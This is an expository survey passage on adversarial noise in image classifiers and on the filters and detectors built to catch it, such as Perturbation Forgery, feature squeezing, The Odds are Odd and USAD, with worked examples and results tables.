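Some regularities hold for several attacks. Cha, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *NCIS*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with untargeted PGD at five strengths, from ε = 1/255 to 16/255. They cut 100 small square patches at random from each of the 5,000 resulting perturbations. In these 500,000 patches, the mean change was roughly zero, and so was the skewness, a measure of how lopsided a histogram is. They found the same with targeted PGD, with PGD under a Euclidean limit and with the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

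This supports the claim of common features, but it doesn't identify a distribution. Every perturbation in the kurtosis table has a mean near zero and a symmetric histogram. The means are near zero partly because the steps are small. With ε = 1/255, no patch can have a mean above 0.004, whatever its pattern. The symmetry is more informative because it doesn't depend on the size of the changes.

Not all attacks share even these features. The main version of JSMA brightens a few pixels and darkens none, so the histogram of its pixel changes has a tall bar at zero and a few large positive values.

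Cha and colleagues used their finding to argue that a smoothing filter, which averages neighbouring pixels, cancels most of the noise. But how much it cancels also depends on how the changes are arranged. If an attack brightens the left half of a patch and darkens the right half by the same amount, the changes have a mean of zero and a symmetric histogram, but a filter narrower than each half would cancel them only near the line between the halves.

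The Square attack, a black-box method that changes whole square blocks at a time, shows why the size of the averaged area matters. Cha and colleagues found that its noise also averages almost zero over an entire image. But a patch inside one block can have the same change throughout, so averaging over that patch doesn't remove the noise.

### Perturbation Forgery: training on a family of noise

A defender could also try to model the noise in more detail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, start from one attack and generate many variations on its noise. They use these to train a detector, which they hope will also recognise attacks it has never seen. The training works as follows:

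1. Run FGSM on 1,000 training images and subtract the originals to get 1,000 perturbations.
2. Treat these as samples from a multivariate Gaussian, and estimate its mean and covariance (how the changes at different places vary together).
3. For each batch of training images, shift the mean and covariance by random amounts, which gives a slightly different Gaussian every time.
4. Draw noise from the shifted Gaussian and erase it outside a sparse mask.
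5. Add the masked noise to half of the images in the batch, and train a network to tell these from the other half.

The mask first selects areas that contain a prominent object or strongly influence a classifier. Within those areas, it keeps only points where the brightness changes sharply, such as edges. Wang and colleagues added the mask because some newer attacks use generative models to produce their perturbations. These attacks change prominent areas and fine detail strongly and the background weakly.

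The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

On ImageNet-100, with ε = 4/255, Perturbation Forgery scored between 0.986 and 0.994 on eight attacks that it had not trained on. The attackers could compute the classifier's gradients but knew nothing about the detector. This is a good result, though five of the eight attacks, including PGD, are iterative relatives of FGSM, so their noise was unlikely to differ much.

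Generative attacks are a harder test. The table also includes scores for a version without the edge step in the mask and for EPSAD, an earlier detector based on a diffusion model. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. A GAN is an older kind of generative model.

| Attack | Generative model | Perturbation Forgery | Without edge step | EPSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | GAN | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.967 |
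| TTP | GAN | 0.968 | 0.724 | 0.700 |
| M3D | GAN | 0.936 | 0.698 | 0.727 |
| Diff-Attack | diffusion | 0.922 | 0.523 | 0.470 |
| Diff-PGD | diffusion | 0.922 | 0.555 | 0.151 |

Without the edge step, the detector does little better than guessing on the two diffusion attacks, so the family of Gaussians around FGSM noise does not fully cover them. CDA is the exception because, according to Wang and colleagues, its noise is spread more evenly over the image.

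The mask makes up for this, but it relies on knowing where generative attacks tend to put their changes. Although the detector never trained on those attacks, its designers had a good idea of what they look like, so the defence still depends on prior knowledge.

The detector also did well on physical attacks against face recognition, scoring 0.9999 on adversarial stickers, glasses and masks. On CIFAR-10, the detector's scores fell to between 0.90 and 0.92 when the attacker tried to fool both it and the classifier. The tests don't include JSMA or the other attacks that change only a few pixels, so they don't show whether the approach works on the sparsest perturbations.

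### Where the Gaussian is only an assumption

In the supplement to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2025), Wang and colleagues assume that clean images follow a Gaussian distribution. They reason that adversarial images should too, because these look the same as clean images and belong to the same classes. They conclude that the noise, which is the difference between the two, must also be Gaussian.

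The last step doesn't follow, even if the others are right. If a coin toss decides whether to flip the sign of a random number drawn from a standard Gaussian, the result also follows a standard Gaussian. But the difference between the two numbers is zero half the time, so it can't be Gaussian. FGSM is another counterexample, because each entry of its noise is almost always +ε or −ε across images. Wang and colleagues nevertheless fit their Gaussian to this noise.

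The fit is also rough. A full covariance matrix for a 256 by 256 image is too large for one graphics card, so they model noise for a 32 by 32 tile and place several sampled tiles side by side. This ignores any relation between neighbouring tiles. Even a single tile has 3,072 entries and about 4.7 million covariances, which they estimate from 1,000 perturbations.

Their theorem doesn't justify the Gaussian either. It states that the noise distributions of any two attacks are close together if neither attack can change a value by more than the same limit, ε. The proof measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the samples to turn one distribution into the other. Because of the limit, every noise distribution is within ε of no noise at all, so any two are within 2ε of each other.

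This argument applies to any noise within the limit, including harmless noise. It also gives a tighter bound on the distance between a clean image, which has no noise, and any attack than on the distance between two attacks. A detector has to separate clean images from attacked ones, so this kind of closeness can't explain why the detector works.

The experiments suggest that the detector doesn't need an accurate model of the noise. Wang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which describes only a vector's direction. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.0024 on each of nine CIFAR-10 attacks. Changing how far they shifted the mean and covariance also had little effect on detecting PGD, but changing the mask's thresholds had a large effect on detecting M3D and Diff-PGD. For those two attacks, the position of the training noise seems to matter more than the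 exact distribution of its values.

Detection also depends on the strength of the noise. A detector trained on FGSM with ε = 4/255 scored 0.991 on ImageNet-100 against PGD of the same strength, but 0.951 against PGD at half that strength. Training on both strengths raised the second score to 0.991.

A test across datasets gives the best clue to what the detector learns. The first column of scores is for a detector trained on CIFAR-10 images. The second is for one trained on ImageNet-100 images, but with noise modelled on CIFAR-10. Both columns show scores against attacks on ImageNet-100.

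| Attack | CIFAR-10 images and noise | ImageNet-100 images, CIFAR-10 noise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.415 | 0.992 |
| MIM | 0.398 | 0.993 |
| AutoAttack | 0.426 | 0.994 |

Noise modelled on one dataset works on the other, which supports the claim that adversarial noise has common features. But the detector doesn't transfer. After training on CIFAR-10, it did worse than guessing on the other dataset, rating clean photographs as more suspicious than attacked ones. It had apparently learned what noise looks like against small, low-resolution images rather than how to recognise adversarial noise in general. It may detect any fine noise that is unusual for the images it trained on. Testing it on images with harmless random noise of the same strength could check this.

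### Where attacks put their changes

The position of the changes also varies between attacks. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) mapped where different attacks change an image on average, and compared these maps with a map of where the main object usually is. The attacks included FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They concluded that most attacks search the whole image regardless of where the object is, although classifiers respond most strongly to the area around the object.

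For FGSM this is true almost by definition. Prakash and colleagues expect the pattern to be strongest in attacks that limit an Lp norm with a large p, such as L-infinity, because such a limit hardly restricts how many pixels can change. JSMA, by contrast, limits the number of pixels it changes.

Average maps can also be misleading. If an attack changes only a few pixels in each image, but in different places each time, its average map may look much like that of an attack that changes every pixel slightly. An average map also can't show a defender where the changes are in a particular image.

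Wang and colleagues describe the generative attacks as concentrating noise on prominent areas and leaving the background almost unchanged. These attacks therefore don't share the tendency to ignore the object, which may have looked like a common feature of adversarial noise in 2018. A defence designed for noise that is mostly in the background would search the wrong part of the image.

Prakash and colleagues warn that adversarial perturbations don't consist mainly of high-frequency noise, meaning sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Perturbation Forgery's mask puts its noise where such changes occur, which suits generative attacks but may not suit others.

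An attacker can also remove statistical differences on purpose. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) did this in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* by making attacked images match natural ones in a network's internal representations.

### When changed data still look Gaussian

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, Smirnov (2024) works out, for a simplified case, how much an attacker can change data before the result must look different. The original data are n independent numbers from a standard Gaussian. The attacker sees them all, then raises each one by a, lowers it by a, or leaves it alone. A defender who knows a, but not the original numbers, has to decide whether an attack took place.

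In a simple test, the defender divides the number line into bins of width a, with bin 0 centred on zero and the others numbered outwards from it. G is the share of a Gaussian that falls in the even bins minus the share in the odd ones. For a = 2, the middle bin runs from −1 to 1 and holds 68.3% of the Gaussian. The bins on either side hold 31.5% together, and the next two hold 0.3%, so G = 68.3 − 31.5 + 0.3 = 37.1%.

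Raising or lowering a number by a always moves it to a neighbouring bin, from even to odd or from odd to even. If the attacker leaves a share u of the numbers alone, the difference between the even and odd shares after the attack is at most

u − (G − u) = 2u − G

The altered data can match the original difference G only if u is at least G. With a large enough sample, the defender can therefore detect any attack that leaves noticeably less than G unchanged.

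Smirnov also proved the converse. If the attacker may leave slightly more than G unchanged, they can choose the changes so that the new numbers are again independent draws from a standard Gaussian. No test can then do much better than guessing, even if the defender knows the attacker's strategy. The table gives the thresholds that follow from his formula.

| Size of each change, in standard deviations | Share the attacker must leave alone | Largest share they can change undetected |
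|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 2 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 90.9% | 9.1% |

By the same formula, an attacker who changes a fifth of the numbers can move each by about 3.3 standard deviations without revealing the attack. An attacker who changes fewer numbers can move each one further.

This works only because the attacker sees the data first. Suppose the attacker has to move each of 150,528 numbers, the number of input values in a 224 by 224 image, by half a standard deviation. Choosing the directions without looking raises the average square from 1 to about 1.25, a rise of nearly 70 times the usual sampling error, so the defender notices at once. An attacker who sees the numbers can avoid this by moving them towards zero slightly more often than away from it. At this step size G is about 3 in a billion, so the attacker can almost certainly move all 150,528 numbers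 and still leave a perfect Gaussian sample.

In both cases, each change is plus or minus half a standard deviation, and the two directions can be equally common, so an obvious attack and an undetectable one can have the same noise histogram. To work out whether the noise is detectable, a defender needs to know how it depends on the data as well as its distribution.

Smirnov shows the same for an attacker who must move the whole sample by a fixed Euclidean distance R. The sample's n numbers are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. The attacker moves this point to a random one that is R away and equally far from the origin. A Gaussian sample is equally likely to lie in any direction, so the new point has the same distribution as a fresh sample. This is possible if the original point is at least R/2 from the origin. A sample typically lies about √n from the origin, so R can be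 almost twice that distance.

In real images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a defender can check much more than the distribution of single values. The attacker also has to change the classifier's label, which limits the choice of perturbations, whereas Smirnov's attacker only has to avoid detection. His thresholds therefore can't be used to calculate how many pixels an attacker can change in a photograph without being detected, but they show that an attack can change most of the data substantially and leave no statistical trace.

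### What errors in Gaussian noise reveal

We can learn about adversarial noise from Gaussian noise even if adversarial noise isn't Gaussian. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) add Gaussian noise to an image, measure how often the classifier gets it wrong, and use that error rate to predict how close the nearest adversarial example is.

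The prediction is exact for a linear classifier with two classes. Its boundary is flat, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, the same as the noise in each input value. If the boundary is a distance d away, the noise causes an error whenever this number exceeds d. The error rate μ is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Solving for d gives

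d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a Euclidean distance of 0.23. This distance doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the length of the noise does. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Random noise of that length causes an error only 1% of the time, but an attacker who picks the right direction can cause one with a perturbation less than a twentieth as long.

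Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network differed most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted. PGD may miss the closest error, so the true distances could be shorter.

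The formula can be far off for a single image. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions "miniature poodle". The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong label, "indri", at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

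A related result holds for classifiers with decision boundaries of any shape. If the error rate in Gaussian noise is μ < 1/2, then at least half of the noisy images are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum probability that a random point lies within a given distance of a region of known probability. The result does not guarantee an error that close to the clean image.

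Random noise and adversarial attacks can lead to the same region of wrong answers, even though their perturbations have very different distributions. In the slices through image space that Ford and colleagues plotted, an error from Gaussian noise and one from PGD lay in the same connected region. This shared region is a property of the classifier, so attacks whose noise has little else in common may also lead to it. A defender can therefore use random corruption to test a classifier without choosing an attack. Ford and colleagues found that error rates under such corruption helped distinguish defences that improve robustness from those that only hide the gradient.

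However, the formula predicts Euclidean distance and gives little indication of how many pixels an attack needs to change. The 150-value perturbation from the earlier comparison with the GoogLeNet attack changes at most 150 pixels, but its Euclidean length is far greater than the distances in these examples.

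## Filters and detectors that make no assumption about the noise, and those that do

If all adversarial noise followed one known distribution, a defender could build a filter to remove exactly that noise. Liang and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they used two general-purpose filters that need no model of the noise. Later detectors mostly ignore the noise and examine how the classifier responds to an image, but both approaches still make assumptions.

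### When a denoiser expects the wrong noise

The Lee filter, which Liang and colleagues name as a technique they avoided, is a classic denoiser that has to know the variance of the noise, σ². For each input value y, it computes the mean m and the variance v of the values in a small window, and outputs

m + (1 − σ²/v) · (y − m)

or simply m if v is below σ². In other words, it averages away variation that the noise could explain and keeps variation that is too large to be noise.

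Suppose the defender sets σ² to ε², the variance of full FGSM noise, and the clean image has a variance of 4ε² in some window. FGSM raises the total to 5ε². The filter then keeps 80% of each deviation from the mean, which matches the image's share of the variance. If the attacker changes only a fifth of the values, the noise variance falls to ε²/5. The filter should now keep 95% of each deviation but keeps only 76%, so it blurs the image more than necessary.

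It does much worse against a sparse attack. If ε is 1/255 and the attacker moves one value in a 7 by 7 window by half the range, the variance jumps and the filter keeps 99.7% of the deviation. To remove that change, the defender would have to set σ² more than 300 times higher. The filter would then flatten any texture with a standard deviation below about 18 brightness levels. (These figures follow from the formula and treat the noise as unrelated to the image.)

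### The adaptive noise-reduction filter

Liang and colleagues classify each image before and after filtering it, and flag it as adversarial if the two labels differ. They expect a clean image to keep its label because classifiers tolerate mild distortion, but they expect filtering to change the incorrect label of an attacked image.

Their main tool is *quantisation*, which divides the 256 brightness levels into equal intervals and replaces every value in an interval with one common value. A small change disappears if the value stays in its interval. Fewer intervals remove larger changes but also destroy more of the image, so the filter chooses the number according to the image's entropy:

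H = −(p₀ log₂ p₀ + p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅)

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. For a colour image, the filter averages the entropies of the three channels. The result is 0 for a blank image and 8 if all levels are equally common. A digit with 80% black pixels and the rest spread evenly over the other levels has an entropy of about 2.3.

| Entropy | Intervals | Smoothing |
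|---|---|---|
| below 4 | 2 | no |
| 4 to 5 | 4 | no |
| above 5 | 6 | yes |

No single number of intervals suited both digits and photographs. Liang and colleagues compared settings by F1 score, which combines *recall* (the share of adversarial images that the filter flags) and *precision* (the share of flagged images that are adversarial). On their training images, two intervals gave an F1 of 96% for digits and 71% for photographs, while six gave 14% for digits and 88% for photographs.

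For digits, the score fell from 96% with four intervals to 23% with five, probably because of the attack's step size. The attack used ε = 0.2, or 51 levels, and most pixels in a digit are close to black or white. With four intervals, each is 64 levels wide, so a black pixel that rises by 51 levels stays in the darkest interval. With five, each is only about 51 levels wide, so the same change can move the pixel into the next interval.

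Smoothing replaces each value with the average over a 13-pixel cross, seven pixels wide and seven high. The filter smooths the quantised image, then keeps either the quantised or the smoothed value at each pixel, whichever is closer to the value in the submitted image. The idea is that an attacker's changes are small, so a filter shouldn't need to move any pixel far.

### One pixel through the filter

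In a high-entropy photograph, the attack might raise one channel of a pixel from 127 to 128. The paper doesn't specify the common value for each interval, but if it is the midpoint, the six values are about 21, 64, 107, 149, 192 and 235.

The boundary between the third and fourth intervals lies between 127 and 128. Quantisation gives 107 for the original value and 149 for the altered one, so a change of one level becomes a change of 42.

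Now suppose that six of the other 12 pixels in the cross quantise to 149 and six to 107. For the altered image, the filter outputs the average, about 130, because it is 2 levels from the submitted 128, whereas 149 is 21 levels away. By the same rule, it outputs about 126 for the original image. Smoothing has cut the difference between the two outputs from 42 levels to about 3, which is still more than the attacker's change of one level.

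Most values are not near a boundary. For example, if the attack raises a value from 110 to 111, quantisation maps both to 107, so the change disappears unless the filter picks the smoothed value.

If a photograph's values are spread evenly over the range, a one-level change crosses one of the five boundaries about 2% of the time. When it does, it grows to about 43 levels. The average change is still more than 0.8 levels, so quantisation alone would hardly weaken the attack on a linear classifier. Quantisation probably works on photographs because it moves values by up to 21 levels, so the attacker's changes, computed for the original image, no longer fit the image the classifier sees.

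### Results

Liang and colleagues tested the filter on FGSM, DeepFool and the L2 and L-infinity versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It flagged 95.00% of 21,673 adversarial images and wrongly flagged 461 (2.13%) of the same number of clean images, for a precision of 97.81%. Of the adversarial images it flagged, 94% had their original label after filtering.

The 21,673 clean images include repeats, because the test set contains only 5,989 images and several experiments used the same ones. Four fifths of the samples are digits, which are easier. The next table splits the results by dataset, on the assumption that each experiment used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

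| Images | Adversarial images | Recall | False alarms on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 17,375 | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 4,298 | 90.7% | 6.9% |

A false-alarm rate of 7% is a serious problem if attacks are rare. If one photograph in a hundred is adversarial, only about 12% of the filter's alarms would be correct. The reported precision is higher because half of the test images were adversarial.

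On GoogLeNet, recall was 89.6% for FGSM at ε = 1/255 and fell to 78.9% at 2/255. For DeepFool, which makes smaller changes, it was 94.5%. An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary is probably easier to move back across it.

Some false alarms came from ambiguous images. GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of mixed fruit "pineapple" with 20% confidence and gave "lemon" 11%. After filtering, the top label changed to "lemon", so the detector flagged the clean image as adversarial.

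To test an attacker who knew about the filter, they modified the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to accept an image only if the classifier gave it the same wrong label before and after filtering. This attack succeeded on 67.37% of 1,000 MNIST digits. Their comparison also gives success rates for informed attackers against some other detectors, and most of those rates are between 98% and 100%.

However, 67% may understate what an informed attacker can do. The paper describes the filter as an extra condition during the search and doesn't mention any way to follow a gradient through the quantiser, whose output is flat almost everywhere. The test also wasn't repeated on photographs, where the filter was already weaker.

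### Attacks that the filter did not face

The tests don't include the top-fifth attack on GoogLeNet, although Liang and colleagues used it to justify not modeling the noise. This attack is weaker than full FGSM, so the filter might well catch it more often.

They also left out attacks that limit the L0 norm, such as JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. They said that filtering alone could hardly remove the large changes these attacks make without damaging the image's content, and suggested splitting the image into regions to isolate the perturbation.

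The rule that picks the closer value makes this worse. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel white (255) in a black area of a high-entropy photograph. Quantisation changes the pixel to 235, and smoothing changes it to about 37. The filter keeps 235 because it is closer to 255, so the pixel stays almost white. The detector could still catch the attack if quantising the rest of the image changes the label.

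So the filter does assume that the noise changes each value only slightly. Its designers also chose the entropy thresholds, the numbers of intervals and the smoothing mask by testing on FGSM examples, with ε = 0.2 for digits and 1/255 for photographs. The same settings then worked on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples, so they were not narrowly tied to FGSM. But all of these attacks can succeed with small changes to each value.

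### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) also compare the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image. They reduce the number of colour levels or smooth the image, and can combine several such "squeezers" in one detector. They measure how far the prediction moves, rather than whether the label changes, and flag the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.

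This uses more of the classifier's output. A threshold can detect a drop in confidence from 99% to 55% even when the label stays the same, which comparing labels would miss. It can also avoid flagging a harmless switch between two nearly tied classes, as in the fruit photograph.

The drawback is that the defender has to choose the threshold. Liang and colleagues objected that choosing it had required adversarial examples from the expected attacks, and that the threshold might not suit other attacks or datasets. A defender could instead set it from clean images alone, by deciding how many false alarms to accept, but would then not know how many attacks the detector would catch.

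Xu and colleagues report detecting 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Their eleven attacks included two that make sparse perturbations, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. They assumed the attackers didn't know about the defence, and left robustness to adaptive attacks for further work.

### The Odds are Odd

A third detector adds random noise to the submitted image and measures how the classifier's scores change. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, argue that an adversarial perturbation is usually tuned so closely to one image that extra noise partly undoes it. The scores then move back towards the true class, even if the wrong label still has the highest score.

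Let y be the predicted class, z another class, f the scores and η the added noise. The detector measures

shift(z) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

and averages it over many draws of η. Noise also moves the scores of clean images, and by different amounts for different pairs of classes. The detector therefore subtracts the average shift for clean images with the same pair and divides by the standard deviation. It flags the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class z.

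For example, suppose noise normally raises "dog" relative to "cat" by 0.2 on clean cat pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a supposed cat shifts by 0.9, it is seven standard deviations above normal. The detector flags it and can suggest "dog" as the true label. (The numbers are invented.)

On five ImageNet classifiers, the test detected at least 99.6% of PGD examples, with false alarm rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues also compared their results with published figures for feature squeezing, but the comparison is approximate because the classifiers differ.

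| Attack | Feature squeezing | The Odds are Odd |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 55% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92% |
| PGD, ImageNet | 64% | 99% |

Feature squeezing had a false-alarm rate of about 5% in these tests. The noise test's rate was about 1% or less for PGD but 4.8% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is no real improvement on feature squeezing.

Roth and colleagues tested perturbations that change fewer values by keeping each entry of a perturbation with probability q and setting the rest to zero. As q fell, the detector missed more of the altered images, but the attack also fooled the classifier less often. They removed entries at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who keeps the most effective ones.

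They also attacked the detector using full knowledge of how it works. The attack averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image so that the perturbation would still work after noise was added. The detection rate on three CIFAR-10 classifiers fell to between 71% and 81%, with 3% to 5% false alarms.

Such figures come from the defence's own designers, who may not have found the best attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that well-designed adaptive attacks could defeat many published defences that had seemed robust when their designers tested them.

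### USAD: testing a batch of images

The detectors described so far judge one image at a time. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a batch of submitted images differs statistically from a reference set of clean ones. It doesn't model the noise either. It measures two properties of the features that the classifier computes just before its final scores.

The first is how spread out the features are. For each set of images, USAD computes

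V = average similarity of an image to itself − average similarity of two different images

Similarity is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so V is large when the features are widely spread. The first statistic is the squared difference between V for the batch and V for the reference set.

The second is how the features respond to noise. USAD makes 200 noisy copies of each image and computes the covariance matrix of their features. It then measures how much these matrices differ between the batch and the reference set.

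USAD combines the two statistics into one number, allowing for the correlation between them. To test whether that number is unusually large, it pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the number for each split. It flags the batch if the original value is higher than 95% of the recalculated ones. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less if clean submissions come from the same distribution as the reference images.

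The guarantee applies to the batch as a whole and doesn't identify which images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by their contribution to the result, or passing a suspicious batch to a detector that examines images one at a time.

Zhou and colleagues tested USAD against Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels, and report near-perfect detection at every budget. A pixel set to an extreme colour defeats a filter that expects small changes, but it can still change the classifier's features enough to be detected.

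These tests followed the paper's main protocol, in which every image in the batch is adversarial. Detection is much harder when the batch also contains clean images. With dense PGD at ε = 8/255 and a reference set of 100 images, USAD detected 65% of 50-image batches and 96% of 1,000-image batches when 10% of the images were adversarial. When only 1% were adversarial, it flagged about 7% of the 1,000-image batches, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. An attacker who sends a few adversarial images among many clean ones would usually escape detection.

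An ordinary change in the data can also cause a false alarm. On a newer set of clean images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the first statistic alone flagged 9.8% of batches and the second 7.8%.

It is also somewhat unclear why the second statistic works. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to respond more strongly to noise because they tend to lie near decision boundaries. But Roth and colleagues found that PGD examples were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than the original images (0.37 on average, compared with 0.27). The USAD experiments on real attacks compare boundary distances between attacks, not between adversarial and clean images. The statistic may detect the unusual response to noise that Roth and colleagues describe, regardless of the distance to the boundary.

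USAD was tested against adaptive attacks, including a PGD attack modified to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic small. The table gives the share of fully adversarial CIFAR-10 batches that each version of the detector caught when this attack targeted that version.

| Detector | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread only | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise only | 39% | 71% | 91% |
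| USAD, both combined | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack was more successful, cutting USAD's detection rate to 44.8% for batches of 50 images. The same kind of attack cut the detection rate of Perturbation Forgery, which trains on modelled noise, to zero. The comparison somewhat favours USAD, because it could combine evidence from 50 images while Perturbation Forgery had to classify each image separately.

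Both adaptive attacks were dense. Zhou and colleagues report no attack that limits the number of changed pixels and also tries to evade USAD, so the near-perfect results against Sparse-PGD apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.
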